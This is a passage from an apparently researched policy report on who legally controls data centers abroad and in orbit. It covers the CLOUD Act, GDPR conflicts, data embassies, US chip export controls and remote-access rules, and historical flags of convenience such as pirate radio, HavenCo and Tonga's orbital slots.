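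Under the CLOUD Act, a provider must disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "within or outside of the United States". *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) identifies this test, rather than the data's location, as the deciding factor. The wording covers data on a satellite as well as data in Dublin. The Act can also apply to a foreign company that does enough business in the United States to be subject to the jurisdiction of US courts.

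Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, argues that critics have mistaken the CLOUD Act for a new surveillance power. In her view, it left the standards for obtaining data unchanged and only made clear that the data's location doesn't matter. Prosecutors still need a judge to find probable cause before they can read someone's emails. She is right about the standards, but foreign governments object mainly to the rule that location doesn't matter.

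American courts disagree on what counts as control over data. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it can obtain it in practice. In the mid-2010s, Microsoft tried to avoid both kinds of control by offering German customers a cloud service whose data it could access only with permission from a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary. It stopped accepting new customers for the service in 2018. Separating an operator from its own servers is possible, but it makes the service more expensive and harder to update.

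Without such a separation, an American company cannot promise that foreign data is safe from American courts. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026), a report critical of the act, cites as proof Microsoft's June 2025 testimony to the French Senate. The hearing was about French data, but the same reasoning applies to Canadian data.

The act only lets the American government obtain data, not switch off a data center abroad or decide who may use it.

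### Agreements between governments

The Stored Communications Act also generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications directly to foreign governments. A British detective investigating a crime in London therefore had to ask the US government for a suspect's emails, and the request could take months. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to lift this ban for countries that sign an agreement and meet standards on privacy and human rights.

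Only Britain and Australia have such agreements. According to Lawfare, the British one dates from 2019 and the Australian one from 2021. They took effect in 2022 and 2024. Neither country may use its agreement to target Americans. According to Balsillie Papers, the US Justice Department confirmed in 2024 that Britain had sent more than 20,000 requests to American providers in two years, most of them to intercept communications rather than obtain stored data. That paper describes this as surveillance without individual judicial approval. The description is questionable, because British interception warrants normally require approval from a judicial commissioner as well as a minister.

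Daskal reports that Britain also used its CLOUD Act agreement to support an order requiring Apple to decrypt data, although the Act says such agreements cannot create a duty to decrypt. She wants Congress to expressly ban such uses.

The European Union has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists a September 2019 joint statement on negotiations and a March 2023 announcement that they were resuming. The talks have since stalled. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a Microsoft-funded Atlantic Council paper, draws on two workshops with officials, academics and companies. Participants said the talks had been well advanced before the U.S. administration changed in 2025, and they blamed politics for the freeze.

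The EU has adopted a similar power. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, due to apply from August 18, 2026, a prosecutor in one member state can directly order a provider to produce data, even if the company is based outside the EU. If a French prosecutor demands the contents of an email account from an American provider, the regulation may require disclosure while American law forbids it. A court can then weigh the two countries' interests, but the workshop participants did not expect this to settle much. Many member states were also late in passing the national laws needed to make the system work.

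### The collision with Article 48

Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article does not rule out other lawful ways to transfer the data.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a foreign authority's order is not enough to justify a company in the EU disclosing personal data. The company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate valid ground for sending it abroad. If a legal assistance treaty applies, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the company's own government.

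On facts like those of the Microsoft case, however, the EDPB's guidelines say that Article 48 does not apply. If an American court orders a parent company in the United States to produce data, and the parent asks its Irish subsidiary for it, the order went to a company in the court's own country. The subsidiary must still meet the GDPR's other conditions before it sends the data. On the EDPB's reading, Article 48 itself does not block this very common kind of order, although DFRLab's summary describes American law and Article 48 as blocking each other directly.

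The Commission's decision that American data protection is adequate may allow the transfer, but the GDPR also requires the company to have a reason for disclosure that European law accepts. If it has none, it must disobey one government or the other. An American company has its headquarters and many of its assets in the United States, where a judge can hold it in contempt, so the United States has an advantage in enforcing its order wherever the server is.

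### Who runs the data centers?

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* estimates how much of the world's computing could come under foreign jurisdiction in this way. In 2024, its researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They ran ordinary searches where the answer was unclear, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. The table shows who operates them.

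| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Same country as the data center (except China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects are expensive enough to account for almost half of the investment. Among projects with known operators, the American share of investment is about 75 percent.

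The researchers then combined this result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent, the United States has a possible claim over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent of the total.

That figure is only a rough guide. It uses investment as a measure of computing power and counts planned projects that companies may never build. Poor public information on Chinese data centers probably inflates the American share, while the unknown operators may lower it. The search question may also have skewed the sample, because it specified "sovereign" projects rather than data centers in general.

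The 76 percent also counts legal claims. According to the study, whether these give a government control depends on its power to enforce them, the company's cooperation and any agreements with other states. An American order to Microsoft about a data center in Kenya would probably meet the first two conditions, since Microsoft can carry it out from its offices in the United States. But Kenya also has a legal claim, and its police can reach the data center more easily.

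### The site, the cloud and the chips

The study counts a company as an operator if it runs the building or provides the cloud service in it. The building and the cloud service are often run by different companies, which have different kinds of control. The American firm Equinix, for example, mainly rents out space, power and connections to customers who bring their own servers. It could disconnect a customer, but it could not read encrypted data on the customer's machines. A cloud company such as Amazon usually controls the servers and the software that runs them, so it can suspend an account from another continent.

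Chip design is a third source of influence. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs. Designing a chip doesn't generally let a company switch it off later, so this influence comes mainly from control over the supply of new chips.

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned Indian oil refiner, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara had paid for its licenses, and India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft could stop the service without entering India, but India had influence over Microsoft because the company does business there and is subject to Indian courts.

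European governments worry about a similar "kill switch" in American hands. Some participants in DFRLab's workshops thought the danger was exaggerated, while others saw the dispute over police access to data as evidence that dependence already gives Washington legal leverage. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of assurance. The lowest requires companies to keep data in the EU, and the highest requires full European ownership and control.

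There is a range of levels because, as the Microsoft case showed, storing data in Europe does not protect it if an American company controls the server. European ownership protects data better, but participants warned that requiring it for ordinary uses would be expensive and that European providers could not yet match American ones in scale.

### Data embassies

A data embassy protects data from the country that hosts it. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, wanted a backup abroad in case an attack destroyed its servers at home. In June 2017, it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for a data embassy in a Luxembourg data center.

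Estonia chose not to rely on the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty that protects ordinary embassies, because it was unclear whether a court would treat a rack of servers as an embassy. Laura Kask, who worked on the project, explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia did not want to be the first country to test this.

Article 3 of the agreement makes the premises "inviolable" and exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Luxembourg's police therefore cannot search the servers, and a creditor who wins a lawsuit against Estonia cannot have them seized. No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, according to Euronews (2019). Like an embassy, the data center still stands on its host's territory, and the host has only promised to stay out. Euronews quotes Estonia's chief information officer at the time as saying "it's our territory, our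 jurisdiction", but "our territory" is too strong.

Estonia also depends on Luxembourg to keep the servers running. Article 2 requires Luxembourg to provide the premises in full working order, at a rent the two governments agree on. Luxembourg could cut off the electricity without entering the room, though this would break the agreement. Estonia is safe because Luxembourg has no reason to do so and Estonia keeps the original data at home. Monaco opened a similar embassy in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

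Saudi Arabia has proposed to turn this diplomatic arrangement into a business. Its communications regulator, CST, opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would hold the data and services of a foreign government, for that government's use only and under its own law.
- An extended hub would be run by a company, under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and a foreign government.
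- A virtual hub would be run by a Saudi-incorporated cloud provider for its customers, whose data would come under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved.

Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that private and extended hubs need a bilateral agreement, while a virtual hub requires only that Saudi Arabia designate the foreign state. The virtual hub is the biggest change because it would give customers of a commercial cloud some of the protection that Estonia negotiated for its government. In May 2026, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still listed the draft as not enacted.

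Data embassies do not limit the jurisdiction of the operator's home country. Suppose an American cloud company set up a Saudi subsidiary and ran a virtual hub for German customers under German law. The United States would not be party to Saudi Arabia's promise to respect German law, so an American court could still order the parent company to produce any data it could reach.

### Storage off the planet

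Some companies sell storage in space based on a similar idea. Lonestar, a company in Florida, offers to store backups for governments and businesses away from disasters and attacks on Earth. In early 2025 it sent a small data center toward the Moon on a lander built by another American company, Intuitive Machines. Lonestar ran tests during the journey, but the lander tipped over on arrival and lost power within about a day.

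A backup in space is harder to physically break into than one in Luxembourg, but it has weaker legal protection unless a government strengthens it. Luxembourg gave up its right to search Estonia's servers, whereas the United States keeps its powers over Lonestar and over any spacecraft on its registry. A foreign government could prevent its files from being read by encrypting them and never sharing the key with Lonestar, but only an agreement with the United States could protect the files from an order to delete them or shut the computer down.

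### AI campuses in the Gulf

The largest ground-based test of divided control is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus there, which would use about a quarter as much power as all American data centers drew on average in 2023. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the deal would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project. Under the plan announced that month, the Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

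The governments announced the deal without publishing its full terms, and Egan wrote two months later that the security measures were still being developed. According to the White House's summary, the Emirates' main promise was to align its security rules more closely with American ones and prevent the diversion of American technology. No American court could enforce this promise between governments against the Emirates. The United States could respond to a breach by withholding chips, which gives it more influence while the campus is growing than once it is complete.

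American law binds the operators more tightly. OpenAI and Oracle must obey American sanctions and court orders in Abu Dhabi as they would at home, and could face penalties in the United States if they did not. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says that chip licenses for the region carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

The data center's power switch is physically in the Emirates. The table shows what each party could do in a dispute, assuming the companies keep the roles they announced.

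| Party | What it controls | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government | Land, police and electricity supply | Enter the site, seize the machines or cut their power |
| G42 | Buildings | Refuse access to the site |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Software, accounts and remote access | Suspend customers, move data out or stop the work |
| US government | The American companies and the supply of new chips | Order the companies to stop, or refuse further chips |

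The United States has more control than the Emirates over the service the campus provides, but less over the machines. If the U.S. government wanted the campus to stop serving a certain customer, it could order the American companies to close the account, which they could do from California or Texas. The Emirates could not easily force them to reopen it. But if the Emirates seized the campus, an American order would not get the chips back. The companies could lock their software and delete encryption keys before they lost access, but Emirati engineers could still try to run other models on the hardware.

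Egan supports the Gulf partnerships but recommends safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power. The risk she describes depends on where the chips are located, since a host with enough of them on its soil could become a competitor if the partnership ended.

### What the host can do

Host governments do use their physical powers. In September 2019, hundreds of German police officers raided a data center in a former NATO bunker in Traben-Trarbach and seized about 200 servers. A Dutchman and his associates had hosted websites there that sold drugs and stolen data. The police didn't need help from the Netherlands or the operators, because the bunker was in Germany.

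Kazakhstan showed in January 2022 that a government can stop computers without entering the building. Many cryptocurrency miners had moved there after China banned the industry, and the country was short of electricity. The national grid operator cut off the miners' power, regardless of who owned the machines or where their customers were.

An orbital data center has no host country that could do either of these things. This removes the check that the Emirates has on American companies in Abu Dhabi, as well as a fallback for the operator's own government. If a company in Texas ignores an order to shut down a data center in Dallas, marshals can go there and turn off the power. If the data center is in orbit, they have to find someone on the ground who can send the shutdown command.

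## Do chip export controls reach into orbit?

The United States controls AI computing abroad mainly by deciding who may receive advanced chips. Its export rules apply when a company sends a chip to another country, and launching a chip into orbit doesn't count as sending it to another country. An American company can therefore launch restricted chips from Texas without an export license. It would need a license to sell the satellite to a Chinese company, but probably not to rent that company computing time on it.

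### How the controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a company needs a license depends on four facts:

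- **Item.** Advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 are in category 3A090 of the control list, and servers containing them are in 4A090.
- **Destination.** Shipping these items to China requires a license. Since November 19, 2026, so does shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.
- **End user.** A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo needs a license wherever it receives the chips.
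- **End use.** Some uses, such as weapons development, require a license even for items that companies can otherwise ship freely.

Most advanced AI chips come from factories outside the United States. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to an advanced chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the plant that made it is such a product. Nearly every leading chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers most of the chips that AI companies want.

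BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip also remains subject to American export controls after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia chips made in Taiwan would still be subject to American export law if a French company put them into its own satellite.

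### Why a launch is not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* excludes launching "a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space". Without that exclusion, a rocket launch would seem to count as an export, because the definition in the bureau's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) starts with any shipment or transmission out of the United States. The State Department's arms-traffic rules, which govern military satellites, contain the same exclusion in the text published by FindLaw.

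Congress has also written this principle into the law on commercial launches. The statute, as quoted in a Federal Aviation Administration guide, provides that a payload "is not, because of the launch or reentry, an export or import" for export control purposes. BIS therefore could not make launches count as exports just by deleting its own exclusion.

Shipping a chip to a launch site abroad is an ordinary export to the country where the site is. An American company sending chips to French Guiana would apply the rules for that destination, and the later launch would not be a reexport. Chips for a launch from Brazil's Alcântara spaceport would now need a license, unless they qualified for the exception for American recipients.

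A launch platform in international waters has no host country. *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* (2024) reports that BIS treats a shipment to such a platform as an export to the country that owns or controls the platform, or on whose behalf it is operated. BIS could use ownership and control in a similar way for satellites.

### Launching, renting and selling

The table shows which steps need an export license when an American company puts restricted chips on a satellite. The answers marked "probably" are inferences from the wording of the rules, which do not mention orbital data centers.

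| Step | Export license needed? |
|---|---|
| Launching the chips from Texas | No |
| Renting time to a Chinese company after a launch from Texas | Probably not |
| Shipping the chips abroad for launch, with a plan to rent large amounts of computing to a Chinese company | Probably |
| Selling the satellite in orbit to a Chinese company | Yes |
| Selling the satellite in orbit to a Brazilian company | Probably not |

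The company would still need its launch and radio licenses in every case.

### Renting time to a Chinese company

For years, BIS advised that renting out computing was not an export because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

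The Bureau of Industry and Security changed course in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center if the exporter knows the data center will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. An exporter that cannot get enough information about a data center's customers must generally assume that the data center will do so. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

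The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold.

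BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", even if their only links are digital, so satellites that share work by laser would probably count as one group. Nvidia's GB300 rack has a TPP of 3,888,000. If the 72 chips planned for each Starmind satellite matched those in the rack, a customer with full use of four satellites would exceed the threshold.

The new rule probably does not cover a satellite launched from Texas. It applies to data centers "wherever located", but only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and the launch is none of these. National Law Review similarly argues that the rule does not restrict who may rent chips in US data centers, because nobody has exported those chips.

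BIS also requires a license when a data center abroad starts serving Chinese companies after the chips have arrived. It treats the change of use as a transfer within a foreign country. That description fits a data center in Malaysia but not a satellite, because orbit is not part of any country.

Unlike in the Texas case, the American company would probably need a license if it shipped its chips to French Guiana and already planned to rent large amounts of computing to a Chinese customer. The shipment would be an export, and the company would know what the chips were for. The satellite and the customer could be the same in both cases.

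Other restrictions would still apply after a launch from Texas. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that Americans may need a license to support certain activities, even if no chip crosses a border. Private contracts can also limit chip rentals. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, Nvidia has said it will not sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia could apply that condition to an orbital operator without relying on export law.

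### Does BIS have the power to regulate renting?

The legal basis for the November rule is uncertain. The 2018 act covers the movement of items and does not expressly mention remote access. In December 2025, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) announced a bill to add remote access and quoted a statement that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign companies use American chips remotely. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported such legislation, apparently because it thought it needed the power.

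BIS has a stronger claim to authority when it requires a license for a chip shipment based on the chips' intended use than when it tries to control chips already abroad. Export controls have long covered shipments in this way, but a new customer who rents chips abroad does not receive any hardware.

BIS also claims that part of the restriction is not new. A 2023 rule requires a license to export chips "for an entity" from an embargoed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now reads that phrase to include a customer that remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing, and advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals contestable. Even on BIS's reading, the 2023 rule applies only when chips are exported, so it has the same limitation in orbit.

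### Selling the satellite

Selling a satellite to a Chinese company counts as an export even if the satellite stays in the same orbit. Under section 734.13, an American exports a spacecraft by transferring its registration, control or ownership to a person in, or a national of, an embargoed country such as China. Transferring control alone is enough, so an American owner would also need a license to let a control center in Beijing operate the satellite. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the same test to sellers outside the United States.

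It is less clear when renting becomes a transfer of control. A customer that uses a tenth of the chips does not control the spacecraft. Renting all of them for five years gives a customer much of the benefit of owning them, but it probably does not count as a transfer either, because the rule concerns control of the spacecraft, and the American operator still steers it and can switch it off.

Most sales to foreign buyers fall outside the definition of an export. The main exception is the sale of spacecraft that service, supply or assemble other spacecraft, which is an export when the buyer is from any foreign country. For satellites under the arms-traffic rules, *22 C.F.R. § 120.50* also covers a transfer to any foreign person. An ordinary computing satellite is probably in neither group, so an American company could sell it to a Brazilian company without exporting it. Sending the same chips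 to Brazil by air would now require a license. The seller might still need a license to give the buyer the necessary technical data and control software.

The spacecraft rule also identifies Chinese buyers by their own location and nationality, whereas the chip rules go by a company's ultimate parent. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company might therefore be able to buy the satellite without a license, as long as its parent in China did not take control of it.

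### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could cover the rental of chips in orbit by regulating remote access, without mentioning satellites. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access to American technology when its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

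According to Freshfields, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. A Chinese company's use of an American satellite would fit this definition wherever the satellite had been launched.

The Senate's version is narrower. IAPS reports that it covers only infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent basic computing equipment and run their own software on it. A Chinese company could avoid it by training a model on a platform managed by the provider, so IAPS recommends covering those platforms too. The difference between the two bills could matter in orbit, where operators are likely to start by running models that have already been trained. If an operator sold only a model's answers, the House bill would probably cover the service, but the Senate bill would not.

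The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter chip controls to the year-end defense bill. If Congress does not pass the act before the congressional term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the act passes, BIS must write rules before any new restriction takes effect.

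### A new gap or the old one?

The gap in export controls for orbital computing is mostly the one that already exists for cloud computing. Any chips a Chinese company could rent on an American satellite, it could also rent from a data center in Virginia, and the November rule covers neither. There is also far more computing power on the ground than in orbit. Measured by TPP, 670,000 H100s equal about 2,700 satellites carrying one GB300 rack each, and only small test satellites have flown so far.

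But foreign operators could create a new gap. Suppose a Malaysian company buys a finished computing satellite from an American manufacturer, has it launched from Texas and rents it to Chinese customers. If the company built a data center in Malaysia instead, it would need a license to bring in the chips and another to rent out computing above the threshold. With the satellite, neither the sale nor the launch is an export, so on a literal reading the company would need neither license.

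BIS could probably close much of this gap without Congress by counting the transfer of a computing satellite to any foreign buyer as an export, as it already does for servicing spacecraft. The launch statute would not prevent this, because the change of owner, not the launch, would make the satellite an export. American authorities could also block the launch through their payload review.

### Countries that launch their own chips

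None of these rules gives the United States authority over a Chinese satellite that carries Chinese chips and is launched from China. American export controls can affect it only by making the chips harder to produce.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules for equipment made outside the United States. A November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. Those factories may need a license even if the finished chips are not going to China.

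BIS also tries to discourage the use of chips that China has already made. In May 2025, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The warning could deter a European satellite company that does business in the United States, but it is much less likely to deter a government-backed Chinese laboratory such as the one behind the Three-Body constellation.

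The United States has partial control over orbital computing by a country that launches its own rockets but buys American chips. If an Indian company wanted to put Nvidia chips in orbit, the United States could set conditions when the chips were shipped to India. Once they were in orbit, it could refuse to supply more, but it would have no further export to license unless the company sold the satellite to a buyer covered by the spacecraft rule.

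## Could operators register where the rules are lightest?

The state that registers a satellite has jurisdiction and control over it, so an operator that dislikes one government's rules might look for a state with lighter ones. Shipowners have done this for about a century through flags of convenience, registering ships in states chosen for their light rules that have little real connection to the owner. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, although most of the owners are based elsewhere.

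### Flags of convenience at sea

On the high seas, a ship is almost entirely under the authority of its flag state, which sets the rules on safety and crews and has a duty to enforce them. An owner saves money by registering in a cheap, undemanding state, and the state collects fees from ships that may never visit it.

Article 91 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but adds that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship." The convention does not define a genuine link or set a penalty for lacking one. One state can require that its citizens own the ship, while another requires only a local agent and a fee.

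An international tribunal weakened the requirement further in 1999. Guinea had seized the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in St. Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that it could disregard the ship's nationality because the ship had no genuine link to that country. The tribunal held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A 1986 United Nations convention would have strengthened the requirement through rules on ownership and crews, but too few states joined for it to take effect.

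Port inspections partly made up for lax registries. A ship has to enter ports to earn money, where it is in another state's territory. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker with an American owner, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships in their ports to a common standard. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. They also rank flags by how often they detain each flag's ships, and inspect ships from the worst flags more often. Owners therefore have a reason to avoid the worst registries, and some large open registries, including Liberia's, now rank well.

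Inspectors in port can check a ship's hull, equipment and papers, but they often cannot tell what the crew did in mid-ocean. A satellite never comes into port, so officials cannot make even this limited check after launch. Their one chance to inspect it is at the launch site, the nearest equivalent to a port.

### How Britain dealt with pirate radio

Broadcasters tried to escape state control at sea long before anyone considered doing so with computers. In the mid-1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on British radio and played little pop music. Entrepreneurs set up stations on ships and abandoned wartime forts, hoping to stay outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles. The stations made their money from advertising, and the largest earned a lot. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) quotes an estimate that Radio London took in more than £1 million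 in 1966.

Britain targeted the people on land who kept offshore radio stations running. The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, in force from August 14, 1967, made it a crime for British citizens to take part in broadcasts from the high seas, for anyone in Britain to assist them, and for businesses to advertise on them. Most of the stations closed without the navy having to board a ship. But officials knew at the time that the act could not reach foreigners who got all their supplies from abroad. Radio Caroline, the best-known station, kept broadcasting from ships on and off for about two more decades.

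Article 109 of the Law of the Sea Convention addresses this gap by allowing several states to prosecute an unauthorized broadcaster, including the flag state, the broadcaster's own state and any state where people can receive the signal. Those states may also arrest the people on board and seize the equipment on the high seas, a rare exception to the flag state's authority. The convention came into force only in 1994, four years after Caroline's offshore broadcasts ended, so states had curbed offshore stations mainly by putting pressure on suppliers and advertisers.

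Article 109 applies only to sound and television broadcasts to the public from the high seas, so it does not cover orbital computing. A government could still copy the 1967 act and forbid its citizens to supply or buy from unapproved orbital data centers. Such a ban would probably work less well than it did against pirate radio, because a company that rents computing can keep its supplier secret, while a pirate station's advertisers had to name themselves on air.

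### HavenCo and Sealand

One of the pirate broadcasters, Roy Bates, ran a station on a fort that turned out to be inside the three-mile limit, and a court fined him £100. He moved to Roughs Tower, a fort seven miles off the coast, and in September 1967 declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. The next year, British prosecutors charged him and his son over shots fired from the tower near a ship, but the court held that it had no jurisdiction there. Officials decided Bates was doing no real harm and left him alone.

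In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs launched HavenCo, which put servers on Sealand for customers who wanted to be beyond the reach of other countries' courts. It accepted online casinos and companies that wanted to keep records safe from subpoenas, but it banned spam and child pornography. One of the founders, Ryan Lackey, expected the company to eventually have servers "on ships, on the moon, and on orbiting satellites."

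HavenCo's legal basis was weak from the start. Britain and the United States did not recognize Sealand as a state, and Britain had extended its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, putting the tower inside them. HavenCo's business plan included accepting British law as a last resort.

No government ever raided HavenCo's servers, but the company attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. The firm that supplied its cable connection through England went bankrupt, and the replacement satellite link ran at 128 kilobits per second, about the speed of a good home connection at the time.

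HavenCo's worst trouble came from Sealand itself. In 2002 the Bates family turned down a plan to stream films from HavenCo's servers, fearing that the United States would pressure Britain and that Britain would then pressure them. That November, they agreed to take over the company and pay its debts. According to Lackey, they broke the agreement within days, shut him out and kept his computers. Bates' son Michael disputes this. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

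Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, since it had rejected every outside authority that might have protected it from its host. It would probably have failed anyway for lack of customers, but his point still matters for satellites. An operator that chose a small state for its permissive rules would also give that state jurisdiction and control over its hardware. If the government changed its mind, the operator might have no independent court to turn to.

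### The barge that did not exist

In the autumn of 2023, just after President Biden's executive order on AI, an organization called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. Data Center Dynamics reported the plan for armed, solar-powered barges in international waters, each with more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, where companies could train AI "free from regulatory oversight." TechRadar valued the chips at $500 million and also treated the barge as a real project.

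Del Complex, the supposed company in Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge*, was an art project by Sterling Crispin. When Vice asked him about the satire, he answered in character as one of the company's researchers.

The hoax was believable because the idea is obviously appealing, but ordinary law would soon have constrained a real barge. It would have needed a country's flag, because any country's warships may board a ship without nationality. Its owners would also have had to buy 10,000 chips from a company subject to American export controls.

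### Tonga's orbital positions

Mats Nilson, a satellite entrepreneur from San Diego, made the first serious attempt at something like a flag of convenience in space. The FCC, an American regulator, had given him permission to use two orbital positions but withdrew it in 1985 because his company did not have enough committed capital. Two years later he began lobbying the king of Tonga, a Pacific island state, to claim positions in the geostationary orbit.

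Private companies cannot claim positions at the ITU, but any member government could claim them for free, without showing that it could pay for a satellite. In March 1990 Tonga claimed 16 positions, almost 9 percent of the 180 or so then thought usable. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) reports that Nilson expected to rent out each position for about $2 million a year, and that Tonga's share would have increased government revenue by about a quarter. Tongasat, a company whose largest shareholder was the king's daughter, managed the business.

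Five members of Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that then dominated satellite communications, protested that Tonga was hoarding orbital positions to rent them out. In 1991 Tonga agreed to keep six and give up the others, and it later added three more. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described entrepreneurs searching other smaller and poorer countries for a government that would claim positions in return for a share of the profits.

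Tonga's main customer was Rimsat, an Indiana company incorporated in Nevis, a Caribbean tax haven. Rimsat leased Tongan orbital positions and filled them with cheap Russian satellites. Capacity there cost less than half the normal price, but Rimsat ran short of money. By early 1995 two rival groups had taken it into insolvency proceedings in Nevis and Indiana, and the Indiana court refused to recognize the Nevis judgment.

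In September 1995 the Russian side, which controlled Rimsat's last two satellites from a ground station in Russia, took them over and told Rimsat's customers in Asia to sign new contracts or lose their service. An American federal court had ruled against the takeover in August, but the Russians replied that no American court had jurisdiction over them and that Rimsat owed them money. Protests from the State Department had no effect, and within weeks Tongasat had signed an agreement with the new Russian operator. Rimsat's links to Indiana, Nevis and Tonga gave it little protection against the people who could command the satellites.

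The ITU later grew concerned about "paper satellites," systems that governments file for but nobody builds. *"Paper satellites" and the free use of outer space* names Tonga as one of the cases behind this concern. Countries could still hold an orbital position with very little hardware. In 2003 Tonga moved an aging second-hand satellite, renamed ESIAFI-1, into one of its positions. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) noted that skeptics could see the satellite as a mere placeholder.

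### Rwanda's constellation and SpaceX's filing

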